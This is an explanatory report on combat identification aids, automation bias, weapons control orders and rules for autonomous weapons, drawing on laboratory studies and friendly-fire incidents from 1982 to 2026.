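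In another Canadian experiment, the researchers made some cues to identity unreliable. When friends sometimes had a conspicuous feature that normally marked an enemy, participants shot more friends. When the enemy's features were uncertain instead, they shot fewer enemies but no more friends. Training therefore needs to teach soldiers how much their allies' appearance varies, as well as what the enemy looks like.

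### Why "friend" is more reliable than "unknown"

One proposed aid for infantry has a laser interrogator on the rifle and a transponder on each friendly helmet. If the transponder replies, a light comes on to show the shooter that the target is a friend. If the light stays off, the shooter can conclude much less, as when an aircraft doesn't reply to an interrogation.

Suppose a shooter meets 100 friends and 100 enemies, and 80 of the friends have working transponders. If no enemy has captured one, every target that turns the light on is a friend. The light stays off for 20 friends and 100 enemies, so a target without a light is an enemy 83 percent of the time. If only 50 of the friends have working transponders, that figure falls to 67 percent, but every target that turns the light on is still a friend.

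A single reliability figure hides this difference. If a dark light counts as "enemy", the first identification aid is right 180 times out of 200, or 90 percent, and the second is right 75 percent of the time. A soldier told that the first one is "90 percent reliable" might reasonably apply that figure to both answers, and would then trust the light too little when it is on and too much when it is off.

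Misuse is the unwarranted reliance on an aid that Hawley described in Patriot crews. Its opposite is disuse, which is failing to rely on an aid when one should. The table shows how much the outcome depends on the user, assuming the first aid and the neutral shooter from the earlier table.

| How the shooter uses the aid | Enemies fired at, of 100 | Friends fired at, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 84 | 16 |
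| Spares every target with a light and judges the rest as before | 84 | 3 |
| Spares every target with a light and is somewhat readier to fire at the rest | 96 | 8 |
| Fires at every target without a light | 100 | 20 |

The third shooter makes the fewest mistakes in total, which is best if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The second would be better if shooting a friend were nine times as bad as the other kind of mistake. The fourth shoots more friends than he would have shot without the aid, although he obeys it perfectly.

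In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used this logic to measure reliance. Researchers can calculate the best response bias for any aid from its reliability, the share of enemies and how serious each of the two mistakes is. A participant who is more willing to fire than this after an "unknown" response is relying on the aid too much, and one who is more hesitant is relying on it too little. According to Bryant, earlier studies lacked a clear definition of reliance.

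### When an aid improves identification

In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), 24 people played an infantryman in a first-person computer simulation. Each participant did the task with no aid, with a rifle-mounted IFF light, and with a hand-held map showing friendly positions. Hit rates were high even without an aid, but both aids raised them further and significantly reduced shots at friends. The two aids were about equally effective overall.

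However, the aids affected participants' readiness to fire differently. People were reluctant to fire with no aid or with the IFF light, but tended to fire with the map. This may be because an empty spot on a map looks like positive evidence that no friend is there, while a light that stays off is easier to read as a lack of information.

In a second experiment, another 24 people used the map with its updates delayed by 10 seconds. They still hit about as many enemies, but they shot significantly more friends and were strongly inclined to fire, whether or not Bryant and Smith had told them about the delay. Even a walking soldier can move far enough in 10 seconds for his icon to be in the wrong place. Participants who knew about the delay still didn't know where each friend had gone, and they would have had to work that out for every target while deciding whether to shoot.

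A person using an accurate aid can do worse than the aid would alone. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which this happened. Suppose a person is right 70 percent of the time and the aid 90 percent. If the person follows the aid on a random four out of five targets and their own judgment on the rest, the pair will be right 86 percent of the time. To do better than the aid, the person has to overrule it mainly when it is wrong, which requires evidence that the aid does not have.

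Zhang and colleagues also tested 36 students in Taiwan, who sorted shapes into circles and ellipses as fast as they could. An on-screen character suggested answers that were right either 82 or 50 percent of the time. Each student completed 1,200 trials and learned after each one whether the answer had been correct. Correct suggestions generally made decisions no more efficient than having no aid, although the aid helped with the harder shapes. The students were slower with the 50 percent aid than with none, even though its suggestions were no better than guessing and they could have ignored them.

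The analysis probably understates misuse. The researchers excluded four students who were wrong more than half the time on difficult shapes when the better aid gave a wrong suggestion, because they thought these students were not engaged in the task. The students may instead have been copying the aid, which is the behaviour that worries armed forces most.

The same paper cites an estimate that aids do more harm than good when their reliability is below about 70 to 75 percent. This can't be a general limit for aids that return "friend" or "unknown". The rifle light that worked for only half the friends was 75 percent reliable overall, but a neutral shooter who used it only to spare targets with a light would cut his shots at friends from 16 to 8.

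### Trained operators searching the seabed

Military personnel sometimes use software that circles suspicious objects to help them search sonar images of the seabed for threats. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested this kind of search with active-duty personnel formally trained in the task. They analysed data from 36 people, who each stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched four sets of images. Participants searched one set without the software during the day. They searched the other three with it, one during the day, one after midnight and one the next morning.

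In the daytime sessions, the operators found 79.4 percent of the main targets with the software and 78.7 percent without it. The data were about 5.5 times as likely if the software made no difference as if it made some. However, each set of images contained only five main targets, so finding one more raised an operator's score by 20 percentage points. The results allow for a gain or loss of about a third of a standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the software slowed operators down, from an average of 89 minutes to 103.

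| Aided session | Main targets found | Wrong cues accepted (misuse) | Correct cues rejected (disuse) | Trust in the software, 1 to 7 | Confidence in false alarms, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 79.4% | 27% | 22% | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| After midnight | 80.5% | 21% | 17% | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Next morning | 78.3% | 23% | 19% | 2.9 | 2.5 |

Tired operators found as many targets as rested operators did, but they trusted the software less and were more confident in their false alarms. Commanders use these confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate an object, so false alarms could waste more effort as the night goes on. The software may not be the reason the hit rate held steady, because nobody searched without it at night. Smith and colleagues thought the operators' experience was a better explanation, since performance had also stayed steady in their earlier study without the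 software.

False alarm rates were about 80 percent in the daytime with or without the software. The researchers counted a correct rejection only when an operator correctly labelled a different kind of target or turned down a wrong cue. Ignoring a rock did not count, so the rate is much higher than the usual method would give. It does not mean that operators mistook four-fifths of harmless objects for threats.

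The researchers kept the software's own hit and false alarm rates secret for security reasons, so it is hard to tell why the software did not help. If it mostly circled objects that trained operators would have found anyway, even perfect use would have added little.

### A robot that disagreed at random

The most striking evidence of misuse comes from a task in which the aid had no useful information at all. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, told 135 people that they were taking part in a simulation of drone warfare and reminded them that children could die if they made mistakes. Each participant went through 12 rounds:

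1. Watch: eight pictures of places appeared for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian ally symbol.
2. Identify: one of the places reappeared without its symbol. The participant had to remember which symbol it had carried, and rate their confidence.
3. Hear the robot: a humanlike robot agreed or disagreed, at random, half of the time each.
4. Decide again: the participant could keep or change the identification, and rated their confidence again.
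5. Fire or withdraw: the participant chose whether to launch a missile.

Participants' first identifications were right 72.1 percent of the time. When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer in 98.8 percent of cases. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent. They also switched between firing and withdrawing in 61.9 percent of those cases. Whether the robot was in the room or projected on a screen made no difference.

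The participants had some sense of when they had made a mistake. If their first answers were also right about 72 percent of the time in the rounds where the robot disagreed, these figures imply that they reversed roughly 53 percent of their correct answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. Those who kept their first answers had started out more confident than those who changed them, at 66 against 49 on a scale of 100. But most of the first answers were right, so the reversals lowered the participants' accuracy.

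The robot's agreement also misled people, though it did not make them less accurate. Participants who heard the robot agree became about 16 points more confident, even though its agreement carried no information. Something similar may have happened near Karbala in 2003, when the crews of two Patriot batteries and a control centre reinforced one another's belief that a Navy jet was a missile.

It is debatable whether the participants were unreasonable. A person who is right 72 percent of the time should defer to an independent adviser who is right more often. The robot had told them that it was fallible but programmed to process images, and they might fairly have assumed that the researchers would not supply a useless partner. They got no feedback on their accuracy, so the only clue to the robot's reliability was how often it disagreed with them. The random robot disagreed in about six rounds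 out of 12, and one that was right 90 percent of the time would have disagreed in about four, a difference that few people would notice.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will act on an aid's advice in a simulated decision to kill without having seen evidence that it works, but weaker evidence that they would keep trusting an aid after seeing it fail. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to follow it. In a second experiment with virtual robots, people trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike.

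Participants also had only their memory to check the robot against, because the symbols had gone. The sonar operators could enlarge the image, measure the object and look again, and they accepted only about a quarter of the wrong cues. The two figures measure different things and the operators had training, but being able to re-examine the evidence probably explains some of the difference.

### Telling users how far to trust an aid

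Wang, Jamieson and Hollands also tested whether people rely on an aid more sensibly if they know how reliable it is. They told some participants the aid's true reliability and left the others to estimate it, which people found hard. Those who believed an aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but people's beliefs about its reliability were only loosely related to how much they relied on it. Participants who knew the true reliability trusted and relied on the aid appropriately.

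Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested ways to show an aid's reliability on the display. In one design, a graphic broke up and dimmed as the aid became less reliable, which improved people's sensitivity. People also relied on the aid more appropriately when a single symbol combined identity and reliability than when the two appeared separately. This is probably because a shooter watching a moving target has little attention to spare for a second indicator.

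Disclosure helped in these studies, but a warning about the delayed map did not. This may be because the user has to apply the two kinds of information differently. A shooter who knows that "unknown" means an enemy two-thirds of the time can apply the same amount of caution to every target, while a shooter who knows that the map is 10 seconds old has to make a new correction each time. If so, having the computer draw the area a friend might have reached could help more than printing a warning.

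Relying on an aid's description of itself is riskier. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) had 41 people look for targets with advice from an imperfect aid. The researchers presented the aid as an expert or a novice, with a stated confidence of 75, 50 or 25 percent. People were more willing to follow the highly confident expert. This trust helps only if the stated confidence is accurate, and people would have placed the same trust in the classifier that labelled a farm tractor as a tank with 93.6 percent confidence.

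In earlier work that Smith and colleagues review, people relied less on an aid that failed on obvious targets, even when it was perfect on difficult ones. Frequent false alarms have a similar effect, because users tire of checking them and start to ignore the aid. Both findings are about disuse, which can also cause deaths, for example if a soldier ignores a correct "friend" light, but gets less attention than misuse after a shootdown.

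A more accurate view of an aid doesn't always improve results. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which some people adjusted their view of an aid as its reliability changed. The study found no evidence that these people did better at the task or caught more of the aid's failures. Someone may know that an aid is wrong one time in ten without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

Disclosure also requires someone who knows the figure and is willing to share it. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Greg Jamieson, who led the University of Toronto team, said manufacturers and armed forces were reluctant to share such sensitive information. "People don't want to tell us how well things work," he said. His team therefore worked out how effective an aid would need to be to help soldiers, and left designers to meet that standard. Even a published figure would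 need updating in the field, because the meaning of "unknown" changes with the number of allies who lack transponders.

### What the simulations leave out

Most participants in these studies were not trained crews. Zhang's, for example, were university students. Studies that recruit soldiers often use small groups. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a Virginia Tech study of infantry decisions to fire, used 12. The sonar study is the best exception, and its operators relied on the software fairly sensibly. But training can reduce misuse or cause it, depending on what it rewards, so these results may not carry over to Patriot crews, who were trained to trust the computer.

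The experiments also put nobody in real danger. Holbrook's participants said they took the task seriously, and those who had first identified a place as civilian were less likely to change their minds, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation. But a Patriot crew that wrongly held fire could have been hit by the missile it failed to shoot down, and fear of this pushes crews towards firing in a way that no laboratory task reproduces.

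Zhang's students had two seconds for each shape, while Holbrook's participants could think for as long as they liked. Haste therefore cannot explain why Holbrook's participants gave way to the robot. Combat would leave a crew less time to check an aid, which should make misuse worse, but there is no direct evidence of this from combat.

The mix of targets was also unrealistic. Half of Holbrook's pictures showed enemies and half showed civilians, while thousands of friendly flights took place over Iraq in 2003 for each enemy missile. People who see an enemy half the time have little reason to doubt an "enemy" label. An experiment with one enemy in several thousand targets would take very long, and a participant might never see an enemy.

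The Canadian researchers wanted to test their findings outside the laboratory. Their simulator, a modified version of the video game Unreal Tournament, ran on ordinary computers and gave them full control, but Bryant acknowledged that it lacked realism. They looked for a suitable military exercise and found that organisers were reluctant to change their training plans for an experiment. The most promising candidate was Bold Quest Plus, held at a Florida air base in July 2008, but it offered no way to measure people's decisions directly. The forward air controllers, who made key decisions in identifying targets, were helping to run the exercise and so produced no data. The researchers cancelled the field trial.

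## Rules on who may declare a target hostile

The volunteers in the laboratory studies decided for themselves how sure they needed to be before firing, but missile crews and fighter pilots have much less freedom. Their commanders decide in advance what evidence is enough, who may judge it, and what to do about an unidentified object.

### Weapons free, tight and hold

American and NATO air defenders work under one of three weapons control orders. A senior air defence commander sets the order for a given area and period, and can set different ones for aircraft, helicopters and missiles.

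- Weapons free: crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly.
- Weapons tight: crews may fire only at objects they have identified as hostile.
- Weapons hold: crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

"Free" and "tight" treat unknown aircraft differently. Suppose 100 friendly and ten enemy aircraft are flying, and a crew correctly identifies 95 of the friends and six of the enemies. Five friends and four enemies remain unknown.

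| Order | Friends fired at, of 100 | Enemies fired at, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 5 | 10 |
| Tight | 0 | 6 |
| Hold | 0 | Only those that attack, or that a commander orders the crew to engage |

Weapons free therefore makes sense where almost no friendly aircraft are flying, and weapons tight where many are. A tight order protects friendly aircraft that crews haven't identified, but not those misidentified as hostile. If a crew's computer labels two of every 100 friendly aircraft as hostile, the order permits the crew to shoot those two down.

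The terms "hold fire" and "weapons hold" can be confused. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop an engagement already under way and, if possible, to destroy a missile in flight, whereas "weapons hold" is a standing restriction. Navies call the restriction "weapons safe", which is harder to confuse with the emergency order.

None of the three orders restricts self-defence. Under the US military's standing rules of engagement, commanders have both a right and a duty to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent (the threat of an imminent attack). Nobody higher up has to declare the attacker hostile first. This exception is necessary, but it depends on what the crew believes is happening. When the Patriot crew fired on the RAF Tornado in 2003, a wrong label was enough to permit the shot under otherwise restrictive rules.

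### What makes a track hostile, and who decides

An object can become a lawful target through its conduct, if it attacks or is about to, or through its status, if a high authority has declared the whole force it belongs to hostile. Governments do this at the start of a war, and crews may then attack any member of that force on sight. They no longer have to judge what an aircraft is doing, only identify whose it is.

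Commanders issue criteria for calling a track hostile. The real lists are secret, so this example is invented. Suppose the criteria are a missing IFF reply, which occurs on 2 percent of friendly flights, a position off the planned routes, which occurs on 5 percent, and a radar signature resembling an enemy type, which occurs on 1 percent. If any one of these is enough, crews will call about 8 percent of friendly flights hostile. If all three are required and they occur independently, crews will call only one friendly flight in 100,000 hostile, but they will miss enemies that meet only two of the criteria.

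The criteria for declaring a target hostile may not be independent. An electrical fault that disables a jet's transponder may also make the pilot abandon the planned route and fly straight home, so one fault can satisfy two criteria.

Identifying a track as hostile and ordering an attack on it are separate powers. In American joint operations one officer, the area air defence commander, usually holds both and decides how far down to delegate them. A headquarters can draw on more radars and flight plans than a single battery can, but asking it for permission takes time. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water first detects a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 250 metres a second, the missile arrives in less than two minutes, and a one-minute call for permission would use more than half of that. A jet first detected at 100 kilometres and approaching at the same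 speed takes almost seven minutes to arrive, so the same call would use only about 15% of the available time.

Commanders therefore tend to delegate authority over missiles and keep it over aircraft. This makes the earlier classification step very important, because a computer that classifies a jet as a missile also moves it from the slow procedure, in which a headquarters checks the decision, to the quick one, which has no such check.

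### Identification by flight plan

Procedural identification means treating an aircraft as friendly because it is where a friendly aircraft should be. Every day, staffs publish an air tasking order, which lists missions, call signs, times and IFF codes, and an airspace control order, which lays out corridors, height bands and closed zones. A return corridor might require a jet to cross a set point at a set height and speed and then make a particular turn. A pilot whose transponder has failed can still be recognised this way, which is why the Defense Science Board wanted such corridors after the Patriot shootdowns.

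The method needs no equipment on the aircraft beyond ordinary navigation, but pilots have to be punctual. Suppose 20 flights return in a day, each with a ten-minute window, and arrival times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five minutes. About six flights will miss their windows. Doubling each window to 20 minutes cuts this to about one. But if the windows do not overlap, the corridor is then open for 28 percent of the day instead of 14 percent, and an enemy who finds it is twice as likely to be taken for a friend.

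Plans also change after takeoff. Tankers arrive late, a pilot short of fuel takes a direct route, and troops on the ground call for air support that nobody scheduled. A missile crew that doesn't receive the pilot's revised plan sees an aircraft in the wrong place. If the plan never leaves one headquarters, every other unit sees an aircraft it wasn't told to expect, as HMS Cardiff's crew did in 1982.

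Identifying aircraft from flight plans is harder when allies are involved. They may run their own air defence from a national headquarters, use a different network, or lack clearance to read the daily orders. Suppose that 200 friendly flights and two enemy flights cross a country's airspace in a day, and that its air defenders receive 90 percent of the friendly plans. Twenty friendly flights are then missing from the defenders' list, so a controller who took a flight's absence from the list as strong evidence of an enemy would be wrong about 91 percent of the time.

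### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. local time. In its brief official account, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command (CENTCOM) reported that the jets were "mistakenly shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses" during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. CENTCOM also reported that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident, all six crew members were safe, and the cause was under investigation.

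"Air defenses" could mean a missile battery or a fighter. Early rumours blamed a battery such as Patriot, but press reports soon pointed to a fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited unnamed people who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 and no longer considered ground fire the leading theory. The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, attributed all three losses to one F/A-18 pilot who launched three missiles. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) found this plausible but could not confirm it.

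| | CENTCOM | Press accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Who fired | Kuwaiti air defences | Probably one Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot, according to unnamed sources |
| Weapon | Not stated | Probably heat-seeking missiles, judging from the damage and unconfirmed videos |
| Cause | Under investigation | Speculation about IFF faults, ground controllers and a mistaken declaration |

The physical evidence suggests that a fighter shot the jets down. A video shows one F-15E without its two vertical tails, and a former pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested small missiles fired from behind. According to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), the warhead of a heat-seeking Sidewinder weighs 9.4 kilograms, compared with 20 to 40 kilograms for the radar-guided missiles an F/A-18 might carry. The F-15E has no sensor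 to warn of an approaching heat-seeking missile, which would explain why one of the jets was flying straight and level when it was hit. None of this is proof, and the two news organisations may have relied on some of the same sources.

#### Which rule failed

If the press accounts are right, the usual sequence of checks should have prevented the shootdown. The former pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots interrogate the other aircraft's transponder and, if they get no friendly reply, go and look. He added that even an F-15E that did not reply should not be fired on unless it showed hostile intent. The Aviationist similarly wrote that wrong codes or a broken IFF set could explain why an aircraft was unidentified, but not why anyone fired at it. These checks fit a weapons tight order, but CENTCOM did not disclose which weapons control order applied that morning, and under weapons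 free a missing reply could have been enough to permit firing.

The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 gave a different version. Its article *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a third-hand summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, states that Kuwaiti forces were on maximum alert and declared the F-15s hostile when they appeared on radar. This is weak evidence, but the remedy depends on who made the declaration. If a controller on the ground made it, the pilot may have arrived believing that the aircraft had already been identified, and the remedy would involve shared flight plans and rules on who may call a track hostile. If the pilot decided alone, the remedy would involve pilot training and the rules for a visual check.

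An experienced former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that a ground controller had perhaps "talked him on, and he's seen what he wanted to see", referring to the pilot who fired, but he thought even that bordered on implausible. He could imagine one accidental launch but not three, and TWZ also thought it highly improbable that a pilot would mistake F-15Es for Iranian MiG-29s three times. But three launches need not mean three independent mistakes. If a pilot has a one in 100 chance of misidentifying a single F-15E, the chance of three independent errors is one in a million. If he mistakes a whole formation for the enemy and fires three times, he has made only one identification error, and the chance is still one in 100. In the 1994 shootdown over Iraq, two helicopters were shot down after one wrong identification.

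The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at the port of Shuaiba the day before, and Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace around the time of the shootdown. Iranian jets were also a danger, and a Qatari F-15 shot down two Iranian strike aircraft that week. Still, about 200 American fighters had joined the operation by 3 March, so a fast jet over Kuwait was far more likely to be American than Iranian. The Aviationist presumed that the Kuwaiti pilot knew allied aircraft were nearby, because the F-15Es seemed to be helping to defend Kuwait. CENTCOM described them only as supporting the operation against Iran, so they may have been on a patrol that Kuwait's controllers were following, or passing through on another mission.

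#### The missing investigation

Seven months later, little more information was public. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, cites CENTCOM in listing the three jets as destroyed by friendly fire, and gives no cause. It also mentions a Pentagon inspector general's report of 14 September, which assessed equipment losses between 1 April and 30 June, after the shootdown. In *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, Valduga (2026) wrote on 24 September that the inquiry was still open and that public information had not fully explained the misidentification.

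New Lines Magazine's opinion piece *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* links the loss of the F-15Es to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and expresses doubt that the cause will be known soon. The comparison was reasonable while a missile battery seemed the most likely cause. It is much weaker if a pilot within sight of the jets chose to fire, because public accounts of that version don't describe an automated classifier playing any part in the decision.

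### The F-16 off Oman

Another possible case arose on 4 December 2026, when the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the coast of Oman. CENTCOM's statement, reproduced in Shafaq News' *CENTCOM* (2026), said that it had rescued the pilot and that the exact cause was under investigation. Two days later The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter jet* carried a Reuters summary of reports, all from unnamed sources, that investigators were considering friendly fire. Officials told CNN that intelligence had detected no flashes on the ground that might indicate Iranian fire, according to Hindustan Times' *US probing downed F-16 near Strait of Hormuz as potential friendly fire*. Iran's military blamed another American F-16, and the semi-official Mehr news agency withdrew its claim that Iran had shot the jet down, as *Iran's military blames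 friendly fire for US F-16 crash* (2026) reports. As of 6 December, mechanical failure and Iranian fire also remained possible.

### Aegis and Patriot

Rules of engagement are written for people to apply, but on Aegis warships and in Patriot batteries a computer can apply some of them by itself. The Navy and the Army divide the decisions between people and computers differently.

An Aegis crew writes its rules into the ship's computer as "doctrine statements". A statement might instruct the computer to engage any track that is approaching faster than a certain speed, below a certain height and without an IFF reply. The captain decides which statements are active and how much the computer may do with a track that fits them. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, describes four settings:

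| Aegis setting | Who does what |
|---|---|
| Manual | The crew directs each step of the engagement |
| Semi-automatic | The computer prepares the shot, and a person decides whether to fire |
| Auto SM | The computer does more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile leaves |
| Auto-Special | The computer fires at tracks that fit the active statements unless a person stops it |

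Patriot's automatic mode resembles Auto-Special, so the machines alone do not explain the difference between the Army and the Navy. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) attributed it to the organisations. On their account, the Army's training and doctrine led Patriot crews to defer to the system, while the Navy treated Aegis as a tool under its crew's close control. They concluded that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways, and that their choices can encourage or limit automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. They also acknowledged that mishaps remain possible, especially when users are under stress.

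The inquiries after 2003 strongly support the Patriot half of this contrast, but the Aegis half is harder to defend. The Aegis ship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 after her crew overrode correct data from their own computer, a far deadlier mistake than any involving Patriot in Iraq. In December 2024, the month after the CSET report came out, USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet. Investigators found that her crew had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, which is the habit the CSET report associates with Patriot.

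Captains approved both of those engagements. Keeping a person in charge of firing can prevent an unintended launch, such as the one Hawley believes happened near Karbala, but a captain who has misidentified the target will still fire deliberately. A crew can also reject a machine's correct identification.

Gettysburg supports the broader argument about organisations better than it supports the contrast between the two services. Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to the shootdown. If the Navy's advantage came from how thoroughly it prepared its crews, a ship that had missed much of that preparation could lose the advantage even while using the same doctrine.

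Aegis and Patriot do not provide a fair test, which would need two differently trained forces using the same weapon. A cruiser's captain has usually served for two decades or more, while the officer at a Patriot console is often a lieutenant. Ships mostly defend themselves and the vessels around them, while a Patriot battery may be guarding a city or an air base with friendly jets overhead all day. Ranking the systems by number of shootdowns would also require knowing how many friendly and neutral aircraft each has had within range.

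### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets American policy on how much a weapon may do by itself. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Patriot in automatic mode and Aegis in Auto-Special are operator-supervised autonomous weapons, a subset in which a person can step in and stop an engagement.

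The 2023 version sets these main requirements:

- Judgement: designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- Testing: the weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- Limits: the weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator.
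- Controls: trained operators must be able to understand the display, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off by clear procedures.
- Review: senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and lawyers must review them.

The policy does not require a person to approve each shot. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, which the Pentagon has defended by arguing that the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the circumstances. A person may exercise that judgement by choosing where and when to switch the weapon on, long before it detects the aircraft it fires at.

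The senior review also has exemptions. One covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vessels and vehicles against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle, provided the weapons do not select people as targets. Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes nearly fit this description, so a new weapon with the same role could avoid the senior review, though it would still have to meet the requirements on testing and controls. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

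The directive's requirement for clear controls is directly relevant to the Karbala shootdown, in which, by Hawley's account, an officer ordered launchers to "ready" without realising that the system would then fire. The directive is less relevant to the Tornado shootdown, because the system's designers could have met every rule about supervision and the crew would still have had a missile symbol on the screen and about a minute to decide. The rules of engagement still determine who may declare a track hostile and on what evidence.

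In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, which would stop suppliers from imposing stricter limits on military use. The order did not change the directive, but it makes the department's own policy a more important limit on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of the directive was still in force at the end of February, when OpenAI published terms from its Pentagon contract that cited it.

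## Which lessons carry over to AI identification

Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement but does not specify when a person's judgement improves on a machine's. Misidentifications that investigators have examined are some of the best evidence on that question. For eight of them, public records show roughly what the equipment reported, what the people who fired believed, and who had better information. The eight do not include the three F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026, because nobody has published a cause.

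| Incident | What the equipment reported | What the shooters believed | Who had the correct information | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Cardiff and the Gazelle, 1982 | A contact with no IFF reply | An Argentine aircraft | The brigade that sent the helicopter | Not published |
| USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988 | A climbing aircraft with a Mode 3 reply, plus one stray Mode 2 reply | A diving F-14 | The ship's own consoles | About seven minutes from first detection |
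| F-15s and the Black Hawks, 1994 | Almost no IFF reply | Iraqi Hinds | The AWACS crew | No real deadline |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile with no IFF reply | The same | Coalition air staff | About a minute |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | The same | Coalition air staff | Not published |
| B-1B near Arghandab, 2014 | No strobes, through a pod that could not detect them | Enemy gunmen | Soldiers on and below the ridge | 27 minutes from the first muzzle flashes |
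| Tor launcher and Flight 752, 2020 | An aircraft 107 degrees from its true bearing | An intruder | Tehran's air traffic controllers | Not reliably known |
| USS Gettysburg and the F/A-18Fs, 2024 | Two unknown tracks | Cruise missiles | Others in the carrier group | Not released |

The Vincennes shootdown is the usual example of people mishandling good machine data. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The inquiry supports only part of this account. The crew did get the altitude wrong, but a Mode 3 reply does not prove that an aircraft is an airliner, and the F-14 label began with a stray reply that the ship's own IFF equipment picked up.

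Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, compare Vincennes with the frigate USS Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft without an Aegis system and did not fire. Electronics specialists on Sides recognised the airliner's commercial transponder code at almost the same moment that Vincennes fired. Sides was not in the gun battle, so the comparison can't show that Aegis made matters worse, but it does show that the data allowed for another conclusion.

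The Patriot shootdowns suggest the opposite, that machines mislead people. Both times, the computer gave the aircraft the wrong label, and the crews had little reason to doubt it. Iran's account of Flight 752 is similar, except that soldiers caused the radar's error by failing to realign the launcher.

Neither reading covers the other four cases, in which the equipment reported little or nothing and people concluded on their own that they faced an enemy. In his preface to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*, Paul Scharre attributed the 2003 shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures", which is vague but fits the table better than either reading. Bode and Watts suspect that "human error" is a popular verdict because blaming imperfect people seems more acceptable than questioning automation. The Navy's public summary of the Gettysburg case supports their suspicion, since it left out the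 ship's faulty equipment. The RAF Board's findings do not, since they listed Patriot's classification rules among the causes.

The table contains only disasters, so it can't show how often crews catch a machine's mistakes or how often machines catch theirs. In all eight cases, though, the correct information existed, usually in another unit. Writers on military automation have drawn many lessons from this record, and five of those lessons are directly relevant to AI.

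### Missing evidence should not default to "hostile"

The crews of Cardiff, the F-15s, the B-1B and Gettysburg all took the absence of a friendly signal as a sign of an enemy. Bode and Watts note that the crew of Vincennes similarly took the airliner's failure to answer their radio warnings as further evidence of hostile intent, though later reports suggest that its pilot was probably not monitoring the channels they used. If so, an airliner was no more likely to answer than an attacker, and the silence was not evidence of hostile intent.

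A learned classifier can acquire the same default without anyone writing it down. Suppose engineers train one on records of exercises in which 10 of 1,000 friendly aircraft were silent because their transponders were broken, and 90 aircraft playing the enemy never replied. Of the 100 silent aircraft, 90 are enemies, so the network learns that a silent aircraft is an enemy nine times out of ten. If a real war has the same number of aircraft on each side but 300 of the friends are silent, only 23 percent of the silent aircraft are enemies.

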